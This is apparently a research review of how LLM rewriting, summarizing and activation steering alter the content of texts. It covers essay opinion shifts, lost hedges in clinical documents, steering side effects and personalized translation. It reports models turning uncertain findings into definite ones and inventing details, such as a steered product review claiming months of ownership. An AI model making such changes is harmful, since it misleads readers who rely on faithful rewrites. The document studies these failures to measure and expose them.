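Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked. Of those 55, 28 said the model had produced less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs were consistent with this. The other 27 were heavy users. A model judge then classified each essay as for, against or neutral on the claim that money leads to happiness.

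The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in 100 people writing alone wrote neutral essays, for example, about 34 in 100 heavy users would.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be happy to let the model write the essay, and would perhaps have written a neutral one without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If the 28 lighter users wrote neutral essays as often as people without access, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 34%. In groups of this size, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

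The experiment also provides little evidence about style, since heavy users often had the model supply the arguments as well as the wording. But heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone, even though they rated them as less creative and less in their own voice. A developer therefore can't take a user's satisfaction as a sign that the text still expresses what the user would have written.

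### Rewriting personal stories

For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) took 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts, transcribed oral histories and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while keeping its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third simply to rewrite it.

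Van Nuenen measured 13 markers of style, such as word length, commas, contractions and first-person pronouns. When the prompt asked for an improved story with the same meaning, every marker moved in the same direction for all three models. On average, the rewrites had 31% fewer contractions, 9% fewer first-person pronouns and 67% more commas, and they used dashes more than four times as often. The plain request to rewrite had nearly the same effects, so the word "improve" wasn't responsible. (He chose the markers from earlier research on style, so the agreement among them doesn't mean that every feature of the stories moved the same way.)

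The prompt to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%, from 1.11 to a still substantial 0.76 standard deviations. The prompt worked better against embellishments such as longer words than against losses such as missing first-person pronouns.

Most of these changes can leave every claim intact. "I cannot stop crying" is more formal than "I can't stop crying" but makes the same claim. The loss of causal connectives, such as "because" and "therefore", is more worrying, since a narrator who writes "because" is giving a reason. The rewrites used about half a standard deviation fewer causal connectives and more abstract nouns, such as "realization". The voice prompt prevented most of the increase in abstract nouns, but causal connectives still declined.

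A count of connectives can't settle whether the reasons survived, as two of van Nuenen's examples show. An actuary says that people in the profession develop unique skills "because of the challenge of getting through the process". Gemini's version has no "because", but it keeps the causal claim by stating that the demands of the profession equip people with those skills. In the other story, a narrator writes, "As I've left school, I don't have many friends." GPT-5.4 changed this to "Since leaving school, I have not had many friends," which may only mean that the shortage of friends began then. The count was also one of the less stable measures when van Nuenen repeated the rewriting.

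The same examples contain changes that none of the markers would detect. The actuary describes selling health insurance as "what we primarily do here", where "we" is the company, but Gemini turned it into the actuary's own "primary focus". The actuary also mentions projecting healthcare costs, and Gemini wrote that the job requires "accurately forecasting" them.

Claude could add claims even when prompted to preserve the author's voice. In one passage, the narrator notices that a stranger in an online group has changed their name to "disgusting trash", gets worried and sends a message. Claude's version adds that this happens "one evening", that the narrator has an "almost instinctive" need to see other people doing okay, and that the happiness afterwards is "not proud, not accomplished".

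Van Nuenen suggests that Claude treated the instruction about voice as permission to make the voice more expressive. However, that prompt asked for the author's voice and emotional tone in place of the story's meaning, so it also differed in giving Claude no explicit instruction to keep the meaning. A prompt that asked for both voice and meaning would show which difference mattered.

### One embedding model, two conclusions

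Van Nuenen nevertheless concluded that the rewrites had changed mainly the form of the stories, not their content. His evidence was the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each story and its rewrite, which was 0.84 for Gemini, 0.85 for Claude and 0.90 for GPT-5.4. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but concluded from its embeddings that models change what essays mean.

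The measurements themselves may not conflict. This model's embeddings normally have a length of 1, so the distance between two of them follows from their similarity:

distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity)

A similarity of 0.85 therefore corresponds to a distance of about 0.55. In the essay study, the "minimal" rewrites with feedback moved an average of 0.23 to 0.31, depending on the model. Those distances were measured on a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out part of the movement, so the full distances were probably larger. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, but the stories could have moved about as far as the essays did. If so, Abdulhai and colleagues interpret a movement of that size as a change of meaning, while van Nuenen interprets it as a sign that the content survived.

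Movement in an essay's embedding doesn't establish that its meaning changed, because embeddings also reflect style. If a model replaces "I think" and "gonna" with formal vocabulary, the embedding will move even if the argument stays the same. If it does this in every essay, the embeddings will all move in roughly the same direction. The comparison with the students' revisions shows that the models changed the essays more than the students did, but it can't show whether they changed the meaning or only the style.

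A high similarity score doesn't establish that a rewrite kept the content. Van Nuenen compared the rewrites' similarity scores with those of random pairs of stories (0.22) and of stories from the same source (0.28). The rewrites scored much higher, which shows that each is still recognizably about the same events. But one story describes a breakup by mutual agreement, and a version in which the boyfriend ended the relationship alone would presumably score almost as high.

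By default, the embedding model also ignores everything after the first 256 tokens, or about 200 words of English. Unless a researcher splits a longer essay into parts, the score may not reflect the essay's conclusion at all.

### What happens to expressions of doubt

Researchers can check one type of commitment at a time instead of relying on overall similarity. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) did this for certainty, using 1,200 clinical documents. They used rules to identify 9,184 findings or diagnoses with a cue such as "possible", "cannot exclude" or "no". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b then rewrote the documents in plain language for patients and summarized them for clinicians.

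When a patient version still mentioned a finding, it kept the original level of certainty in only 34% to 39% of cases. In another 43% to 45%, it removed the wording that signaled uncertainty and stated the finding as definite. It expressed greater doubt than the original in only 1% to 2%. The summaries for clinicians kept the level of certainty somewhat more often, in 43% to 46% of cases.

Du and colleagues also calculated BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts. It was around 82% in every condition, even when an explicit instruction to preserve uncertainty raised the share of uncertainty levels preserved to 63%. Similarity scores can therefore stay about the same even when the share of preserved levels changes greatly.

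The exact percentages deserve some caution. Two of the authors checked a sample of the automatically extracted cues and findings and judged 82% of them correct. More than a third of the cues express a clear absence, as in "no pneumonia", so the figures don't measure doubt alone. Automatic matching may also miss doubt that a patient version expresses in everyday words, such as "we can't tell yet".

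The study has no plain paraphrases to compare with the patient versions, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from the style. Belem and colleagues made that comparison by having models both paraphrase scientific findings and rewrite them as news. The models also paraphrased sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. The table shows how many percentage points the style request added to the share of sentences whose certainty changed.

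| Model | Scientific finding as news | Radiology finding for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | +6.8 | −13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +26.7 | −9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | +14.6 | −12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | +5.3 | −12.3 |

The news style made every model less faithful to the source's certainty, but simplifying for a patient made four of the five more faithful. So changing the style has no fixed effect on faithfulness, even for one type of commitment. This measure covers only certainty, so the patient versions may still have lost other things, such as anatomical detail. The result doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who compared patient versions of whole documents with summaries, while Belem and colleagues compared patient versions of single sentences with paraphrases.

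Some conventions of news writing change how certain a finding sounds. Reading through the outputs, Belem and colleagues saw that Claude and Gemini often used openings such as "Scientists have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept "We find" and the original verbs, and its certainty changed less. But journalistic conventions probably don't explain all of the change, because human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the source in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. This comparison is rough, since the journalists had other information and other goals.

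A larger model doesn't reliably keep the meaning better. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings, fewer than Haiku's 74.8%. But the full GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than the nano version's 44.3%.

Kaliutau cites *Epistemic Erosion* (Nnamdi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that summaries and rewrites can change the certainty of claims in clinical, legal and scientific text. The paper's subtitle describes this as an error class "beyond hallucination". A rewrite that changes "may cause" to "causes" doesn't have to invent a drug, disease or number, so a reader who checks only for invented facts could easily approve it.

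### Rewrites that drift the same way

Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested raised the certainty of a text 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But on scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often, and on radiology findings, Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

Cautious sentences have more room to become confident, but this doesn't fully explain why models raise certainty more often than they lower it. In the scientific data, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences and lowered it in 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. In summaries of whole abstracts, increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, although Belem and colleagues haven't checked that measurement against human judgments.

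Repeated rewriting can make the drift worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology findings once, it made about 20% of them sound more certain. After five successive paraphrases, each based on the last, the figure was 40%. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Another round of polishing may therefore remove more qualifications, depending on the kind of text.

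Style also drifts in a common direction. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that rewriting by models reduced variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewritten story to its original using only stylistic features. He succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. Contractions became rarer in transcribed speech but slightly more common in recollections that were already formal, which suggests that the models moved both toward the same middle register.

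Sourati and colleagues also report that the texts kept their core content. This can be true even though the texts lost information about how certain the claims were, since "the drug may cut relapses" and "the drug cuts relapses" arguably have the same core. That standard may be enough for people who want only the gist, but it is too loose for a medical report.

Errors that mostly go in the same direction matter because they don't cancel out. If models mostly strengthen claims, a thousand rewritten abstracts will be more confident overall than the originals, and comparing several rewrites or several models won't necessarily reveal the change. If models weakened claims as often as they strengthened them, the overall confidence would stay about the same, even with many individual errors.

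It is less clear whether models also push opinions in a common direction. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models moved the student essays toward support for self-driving cars. Their examples fit this, but the models' revisions used both positive and negative words more often, and the movement on the plots could come from changes in style. A direct test would have readers record the position each essay takes before and after the edit, without knowing which version they are reading.

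The cause of the drift is also uncertain. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between whether a model already treats a claim as true and whether it strengthens that claim. They suggest that training on human preferences may contribute, as do Abdulhai and colleagues. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which human preference data penalized expressions of uncertainty, but that work concerned answering questions rather than rewriting. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a model the same rewriting task before and after preference training.

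## What else moves when a model is steered toward a style?

Activation steering changes a model's style by acting directly on its internal activations, so it doesn't need a written request, which a model can misread. But steering usually changes other traits along with the style. Researchers have measured many of these side effects, though they have seldom compared a steered text with a source text.

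### From activations to steering vectors

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers update before the model chooses the next token. You can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some traits, including sentiment and truthfulness, seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space, as Braun explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Moving the activations along one of these directions makes the trait stronger or weaker in the output.

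Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, use this idea to make a Llama 3 model sound angry, joyful or afraid. To find a direction for anger, they run thousands of angry Reddit comments through the model and average the activations at each layer. They do the same for comments that express other emotions, then subtract this average from the angry one. The difference is the steering vector, v. While the model writes, they add it to the activations, h:

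h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength, which is zero for the neutral output.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of comments have in common, such as being written in English, and keeps whatever differs between them. If the angry comments were more often about politics, the vector would push the model toward politics as well as anger.

Matching the texts more closely should reduce this problem. *StyleVector*, a method from *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), compares each text a user wrote with a general model's answer to the same request. Both texts are about the same subject, so the subject should cancel and leave the user's style. The method assumes that the model's answer contains only the content the request calls for, but two answers to one request can easily differ in content. If a user's restaurant reviews always mention the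 price and the model's never do, that user's style vector will probably include mentioning prices.

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to pick out finer features. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so each number in an activation usually plays a part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the activation into a much longer list, f, in which most entries are zero:

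f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

Wₑ and bₑ are numbers that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A second step, W_d f + b_d, approximates the original activation from the list f. Training penalizes both poor reconstruction and large values in f, so the network learns to describe each activation with only a few features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing, so a developer could make the wording more informal without changing the political content.

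Chen and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder in GLASS, their method for imitating a user's writing. They average the feature values over everything in a user's history instead of choosing features one by one, convert the average back into a steering vector, and add another vector for the kind of text the user is asking for. They expect the averaging to smooth out the content of individual texts. That should work for a subject the user wrote about once, but the vector for a columnist who only writes about tax would presumably still encode some of that subject.

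### A picture with two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for style and one for content, and a steering vector of length 1 had a content component of 0.2. Its style component would be about 0.98, because the squares of the two components must add up to 1.

At a strength of 5, the vector moves the style by 4.9 and the content by 1.0. At 10, it moves them by 9.8 and 2.0. Lowering the strength reduces the unwanted change in content, but it reduces the change in style by the same proportion. It would be better to subtract the content component from the vector so that it moves only the style.

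Real content is more complicated than this picture, since a hedge, a dose and an attribution are unlikely to share a single direction. But the picture does make testable predictions. A side effect should grow in proportion to the steering strength. The cosine of the angle between two directions, here 0.2, should predict how much steering along one moves the other. Side effects should also be mutual, because the cosine is the same whichever direction is steered. If steering toward formality makes a model more cautious, steering toward caution should make it more formal.

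### Testing the picture on 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, collected data on how steering a model toward one behaviour affects others. They listed 67 behaviours, from humour and empathy to caution about numbers, and tried to steer two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B toward each. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the steering vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. They applied the vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, generating four answers each time. Another model then rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

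Steering toward one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. Most of these were modest, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 rating points over the full range of strengths, although a few on the smallest model exceeded a whole point. Random vectors changed the ratings by less than 0.01, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the side effects.

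As predicted, the relationship between steering strength and rating was roughly linear for most prompts, at least within the range where the text stayed fluent. Tests rejected a linear fit for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was slight.

The prediction about angles did much worse. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version at most 23%. In addition, among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects in opposite directions. On the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

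One reason is that the vector is added at a middle layer, and the later layers transform it before it affects any words. In the two-dimensional example, those layers could triple the content component from 0.2 to 0.6 or reduce it to zero, and we can't tell which from the angle at the middle layer.

A straight direction may also describe the behaviour poorly. Braun studied 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found steering more reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. When they pointed in many directions, their average represented few of them well. This may help explain why a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the reverse effect, on some prompts.

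### More elaborate or more terse

In each model, a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured. The pattern ranges from answers that give only the minimum to answers that add unrequested examples, explanations and next steps. Many vectors with quite different names evidently change how much a model elaborates.

This pattern persisted when the researchers corrected the ratings for answer length, so it isn't just the judge reacting to long texts. The pattern probably matters for fidelity. Steering the smaller Gemma model toward minimal answers lowered its rating for giving examples by 0.92 points. If the same happened in a summary, the model might leave out examples from the source, and a vector that encourages elaboration might add examples that aren't in the source. But these prompts mostly asked for answers, code or stories,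 and the researchers didn't measure what a rewrite kept. About half of the individual side effects also came mostly from something other than this pattern.

Some of the 67 behaviours concern content. One of these, "context faithfulness", is whether an answer keeps to the information in a supplied document. For example, one prompt supplies a passage about tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, and asks how long they are and how they survive drying out. A judge could notice if the answer added facts from elsewhere. However, the overall percentages combine this behaviour with others, such as humour and analogies, so they don't show how often a style vector changes the facts.

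Other ratings that seem relevant depend mainly on how careful an answer appears. An answer that said tardigrades are "roughly 4 to 6 mm" long could score well for caution about numbers while being wrong by a factor of ten.

The ratings are somewhat uncertain. A second judge, from another model family, agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers both rated. But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement met the researchers' own standard for only four. The finding that steering has many side effects is fairly secure, but the size of any particular one is less certain.

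### Predicting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues also looked for a way to forecast side effects using only the unsteered model. Their method has two parts, which they train on ordinary answers. One is a map, W, that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place. The other is a probe for each behaviour, r, which estimates from the later activations how strongly an answer shows that behaviour. The forecast for steering toward behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is

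forecast = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The method carries the steering vector forward to the later layer and measures how far it points toward what the probe detects. Unlike a cosine, the forecast can change when the two behaviours swap places, because they play different roles in the formula.

For unseen vectors, the method ranked the side effects with an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

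Its advantage over the cosine is smaller than this suggests. The cosine got the direction right in 66% to 75% of its own top tenth of predictions, and the difference between the methods wasn't statistically significant. Both methods were less accurate at picking out the largest side effects than simply knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering.

A developer could still use such forecasts to decide which behaviours to check first. Forecasting a loss of fidelity would be harder, because telling whether an output has dropped a hedge requires comparing it with the source.

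### Do the facts stay the same?

Diallo and colleagues describe a style as a filter over the same content, so that "the facts stay the same, but the phrasing shifts". They tested how readers perceive the emotion and how clear they find the text, but not whether the facts stay the same.

They steered the model toward six emotions at eight strengths, and 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of the resulting texts. Each person rated how strongly a text expressed each emotion and how easy it was to understand, both from 0 to 7. The table gives the average ratings for three emotions.

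| Steered toward | Rating | Strength 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.34 | 3.10 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.91 | 5.66 | 5.58 | 4.10 |
| Disgust | Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.86 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.83 | 5.70 | 4.97 | 2.77 |
| Fear | Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 2.53 | 4.80 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.79 | 5.69 | 5.43 | 4.11 |

Up to a steering strength of about 0.15, people noticed more of the target emotion and found the text nearly as clear as before. Beyond that, clarity fell, especially when steering toward disgust. Steering toward surprise hardly worked at any strength. Steering toward one emotion also increased others. For example, texts steered toward anger seemed to express more disgust and sadness.

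In the sample texts, the facts appear to change along with the style. One prompt is about a typical day for a family in the 1980s. In the neutral version, the father commutes to an office job, the mother shops for fresh produce, and everyone watches television together. In the version steered toward anger at a strength of 0.20, the children wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and the mother washes everything by hand because she has no washing machine. In the version steered toward sadness, the father works long hours in a factory for little pay. In the joyful version, the family spends the afternoon at the park.

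The families' circumstances have changed along with the mood. A model probably has to change them to write an angry account of a pleasant day. None of these versions is unfaithful, because the prompt supplies no source and all of the families are invented. But if the neutral version had been the source, the angry one would have changed several of its claims. Comprehensibility ratings would have done little to reveal this, since at that strength they averaged only about a third of a point below the neutral level.

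Most of the other prompts also call for invention or opinion, such as a fairy tale or a comparison of coffee and tea. An exception is a request to summarize the plot of *The Lord of the Rings*. Checking the steered summaries against the book would have been a simple test of whether steering changes the facts.

### When the answer loses the question

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, text formatting, manipulative behaviour, personas such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and prompted both it and a GPT-4 model to take on the same behaviours. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

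The steered answers had an average relevance of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Coherence covers only logic and fluency, but relevance partly measures content, since answers lose points for hallucinations as well as digressions. Because the score combines the two, we can't tell from a relevance of 44.0 how many of the facts were wrong.

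The averages may also make steering look worse than it would be in careful use. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and both scores approached zero at the highest. The paper's description suggests that the averages include those trials, though no sensible developer would choose such settings. Even the requested trait usually became stronger at first and then weaker as the strength increased. The two-dimensional picture can't explain this, because in that picture stronger steering always produces more of the style.

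Steering was slightly better than prompting the same model for personality traits, with an average score of 90.8 for showing the trait, compared with 87.9. It was much worse for public figures, at 51.4 compared with 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life. If a user wants explanations in the style of a favourite physicist, steering might change how the model writes without giving it the physics knowledge it needs.

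One of the 50 behaviours was hallucination, and steering increased it by more than 60 points relative to prompting. Steering toward hallucination can therefore make a model invent much more, although nobody would choose that direction to get a friendlier tone. Researchers have also tried to steer models toward factual answers. The hallucination result doesn't show whether an ordinary style vector also moves a model toward hallucination, and the angle between the style and hallucination vectors would be a poor way to find out.

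### Plain instructions have side effects too

Prompting a model to use a style can have side effects too. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 125 papers on conversational agents and found 13 style words that researchers often put in their prompts, including "friendly", "expert" and "polite". They asked eight models to "be friendly", for example, and compared each response with one from the same model without the style word. They told the models to keep both responses to about the same length.

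A model judge then decided which of the two responses was friendlier, which was more professional, and so on for all 13 words. If asking for friendliness didn't affect professionalism, the judge should pick the friendly response as more professional about 50% of the time. Across all pairs of different words, the rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and by at least 10 points in 59% of pairs.

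Many of these effects are unsurprising, since a friendly response will usually seem caring too. Others may not be what a developer wants. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made six of the eight models seem less professional. For Llama 3.1 8B, the friendly response was judged more professional in only 37.6% of comparisons.

The results resemble those for activation steering in other ways. The similarity in meaning between two style words explained only about 13% of the variation in side effects on average, so a developer can't reliably guess them from the words' meanings. The effects were also often lopsided. Asking for a helpful response tended to make it more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing one tended to make it less helpful.

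All of these comparisons are judgments of style, although "informative" comes close to content. But Cho and colleagues also examined some responses from one Gemma model and found that the style words had changed their content. Friendly responses had more reassurance, offers of help and good wishes, while expert responses had more mechanisms, alternatives and unusual cases. Since the responses were about as long as the neutral ones, the new material must have replaced something. We can't tell from the win rates whether the replaced material was padding or a warning the user needed.

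Asking for both qualities, as in "Please be friendly but professional", moved the unwanted side effect 28.5 points in the right direction but weakened the requested style by 13.5 points across the combinations that the researchers chose for this test. When they used a steering vector for the correction instead, on the six open models, the side effect improved by 19.2 points and the requested style weakened by 21.9. The plain instruction worked better here, even though steering is supposed to give finer control.

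### Steering toward one person's writing

Personalization usually targets a particular person's way of writing, which is harder to define than friendliness. Chen and colleagues tested GLASS on news headlines, research paper titles, product reviews and Reddit posts. The model writes the headlines and titles from an article or abstract, so the evaluation could have checked whether they were faithful to that source.

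The evaluation measured resemblance to the user in two ways. The first was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with the text the user wrote. This gives some indirect credit for accurate content, since the user's own headline is probably accurate. The second was a set of GPT-5 ratings on five criteria, including consistency of style, distinctiveness, and "content personalization", which is whether an output selects and frames content as the user would. None of the five criteria measures whether a headline is true to its article.

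GLASS had the best average ratings on all four tasks, though they were only 1.99 to 2.16 out of 5. *StyleVector* was close behind on headlines, at 1.95 compared with 2.09. Chen and colleagues also varied the topics in the users' histories and found that vectors from the sparse autoencoder lost less of their benefit than other vectors. This suggests that the autoencoder vectors carry less information about topic, but it doesn't show that the outputs keep what their sources say.

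One of the examples that Chen and colleagues present as a success changes the meaning of the user's headline, which was "Instagram And Facebook Remove Posts Offering Abortion Pills". The unsteered model wrote that the companies had begun removing "some of these posts", which is a poor headline because readers can't tell which posts it means. GLASS wrote "Facebook and Instagram began removing posts about abortion", which Chen and colleagues praise for being more concise. But posts that offer pills are only a small part of all posts about abortion, so the steered headline implies a much broader removal than the user's headline does.

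One user's title for a mathematics paper compares two methods. The unsteered title mentions only one of them, and steering changed which one was mentioned.

The product reviews show a different risk, which is that steering can add invented facts. One user had written about using a product for more than two weeks. The unsteered review doesn't include how long the writer has owned the product, but the steered one gives the time as "a few months". The user's reviews draw on personal experience, so a convincing imitation has to include some, and the model made it up. Anyone who posted such a review without reading it closely would be making a false statement in their own voice.

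Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, check the output against a source, as do researchers who steer translations. Their models rewrite a text in the style of another author, based on a sample of that author's writing. To find the direction for tone, they have a model paraphrase the sample in the opposite tone, then subtract the paraphrases' activations from the original sample's. They repeat this for aspects such as perspective, structure and figurative language, and combine the resulting directions. These directions share a common part but conflict in the rest, so a simple average would cancel some of the author's style.

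This steering method reduces one kind of content error, the copying of wording from the user's writing sample. When the researchers showed a model the sample and asked it to imitate the style, the model copied wording from the sample into the rewrite. Steered rewrites shared much less wording with the sample. A user whose old emails mention a colleague's illness would presumably be less likely to find the illness mentioned in a new email to a client.

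It is less clear whether the rewrites kept the content of their sources. With the better of the two models, the average cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of source and rewrite was 0.82 for Reddit posts, 0.75 for tweets and 0.86 for longer texts. These scores were higher than those of two simpler steering methods, but Pauli and colleagues found such scores unreliable for texts with deliberate errors. Tran and colleagues also used a trained measure of whether two texts imply each other, which comes closer to checking whether a rewrite keeps the source's commitments. Across the two kinds of measure, their method had mixed results against a rival system trained for the task. They compared their method with seven others, but none was a plain paraphrase by the same model, so the effect of the style itself remains unknown.

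Tran and colleagues warn that stronger steering can distort the content, and their method searches for a suitable strength for each text. It rejects a strength if the output starts repeating itself or breaks off, and it favors strong steering that doesn't move the model's word probabilities too far from normal. The search doesn't compare the output with the source, so a fluent rewrite that changed "may cause" to "causes" could pass every check, and the search might then try a higher strength.

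## Does translating in a preferred style cost accuracy?

A personalized translation should be easier to check for accuracy than a personalized review, because it can be compared with its source text. However, researchers have mostly relied on a single score for overall quality.

Early work controlled one attribute at a time. According to *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, researchers have adjusted the politeness or formality of machine translations since at least 2016. In 2017, Ella Rabinovich and colleagues tried to preserve the original author's traits, and in 2018 Paul Michel and Graham Neubig adapted a system to individual speakers. Most early methods for formality and gender required further training on a predefined attribute, but newer systems can follow a prompt or a few examples.

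The risk to accuracy depends on what the system adapts to. An author's traits are already in the source, so preserving them is part of translating accurately. A formality setting often only makes a choice that the translator would have to make anyway, such as between *du* and *Sie* in German. Consistent with this, *Attribute-Controlled Translation with Preference Optimization* (2026) reports both better control of formality and gender and better translation quality in tests covering 71 language pairs. A particular translator's habits are a harder case because they come from outside the source and can affect any sentence.

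### Imitating one translator

*Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* tests whether a model can translate like one particular person. The researchers used Anne Frank's diary and six novels, including *Pinocchio*, *Crime and Punishment* and the Chinese classic *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Each book was written in a different language and has two English versions by professional translators. The researchers tested three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

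To measure style, the researchers trained classifiers to tell apart translations by the two human translators and the model. The classifiers were right 86% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Two people who tried to sort 100 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* into human and machine translations were right only about 60% of the time. But the classifiers were given only the English text, so they could use any difference between the versions, including differences in content. If one translator tends to spell out what the author left implicit, a model that adds explanations will look more like that translator to the classifiers.

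All the imitation methods used the same 20 sample translations. The simplest method put the samples in the prompt, and another had GPT-4o turn them into written guidelines. The guidelines for one translator of *Crime and Punishment* include adding undertones such as defiance or sarcasm "that may not be explicit in the original". A model that follows this advice will add commitments because the style request calls for them.

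The other methods changed the model's activations. One added an average difference vector, and another, ReFT, trained a small adjustment on the samples. The researchers' own method used a sparse autoencoder to select the 40 features that best distinguished the target translator's samples from other translations. It then raised the features typical of the target and lowered those typical of the other translations.

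The table shows, for each method, the average probability that the classifier gave to the target translator and the average COMET score. The guidelines and the sparse autoencoder each had two versions, and the table shows results for the version that contrasted the target with the other human translator.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 0.10 / 0.69 | 0.08 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.70 |
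| Written guidelines | 0.20 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.70 |
| 20 samples in the prompt | 0.24 / 0.69 | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.73 |
| Average difference vector | 0.22 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.70 | 0.36 / 0.70 |
| ReFT | 0.22 / 0.70 | 0.34 / 0.67 | 0.38 / 0.70 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.33 / 0.72 |

Every method moved the output toward the target translator's style, and COMET scores hardly changed. The largest drop was 0.04, for ReFT on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers conclude that steering can personalize a translation while preserving its quality, and the version published in 2026 also reports robust results for both personalization and quality.

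However, the personalization was modest. Even the best method gave the target translator an average probability of only 0.38. With the sparse autoencoder, the label on Gemma 2 9B's output changed from machine to the target translator in 29% of paragraphs. A loss of accuracy in only those paragraphs could be hard to see in an average over all paragraphs. If COMET fell by 0.05 in those paragraphs and stayed the same in the rest, the average would fall by less than 0.015.

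Stronger steering did reduce COMET. The sparse autoencoder results in the table use a strength of 5, which the researchers chose after trying many values on the smallest model. At strengths up to 3, the style score was close to that of prompting with 20 samples. Between 3 and 10, it was generally higher, with almost no change in COMET. COMET fell substantially at strengths of 10 or more and collapsed at 50 or more.

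At these extreme strengths, the classifier could not measure success. In *Around the World in Eighty Days*, a judge tells two prisoners they will get their money back when they leave prison. At a strength of 50, the translation of this line was a string of words in which "goodness" kept recurring, and the classifier attributed it to the human translator. For some languages, the classifier's average probability that a human had written the output approached 100% as the text turned into nonsense. COMET gave this output a score of 0.20, so it can at least detect a complete breakdown.

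### What the COMET score compared

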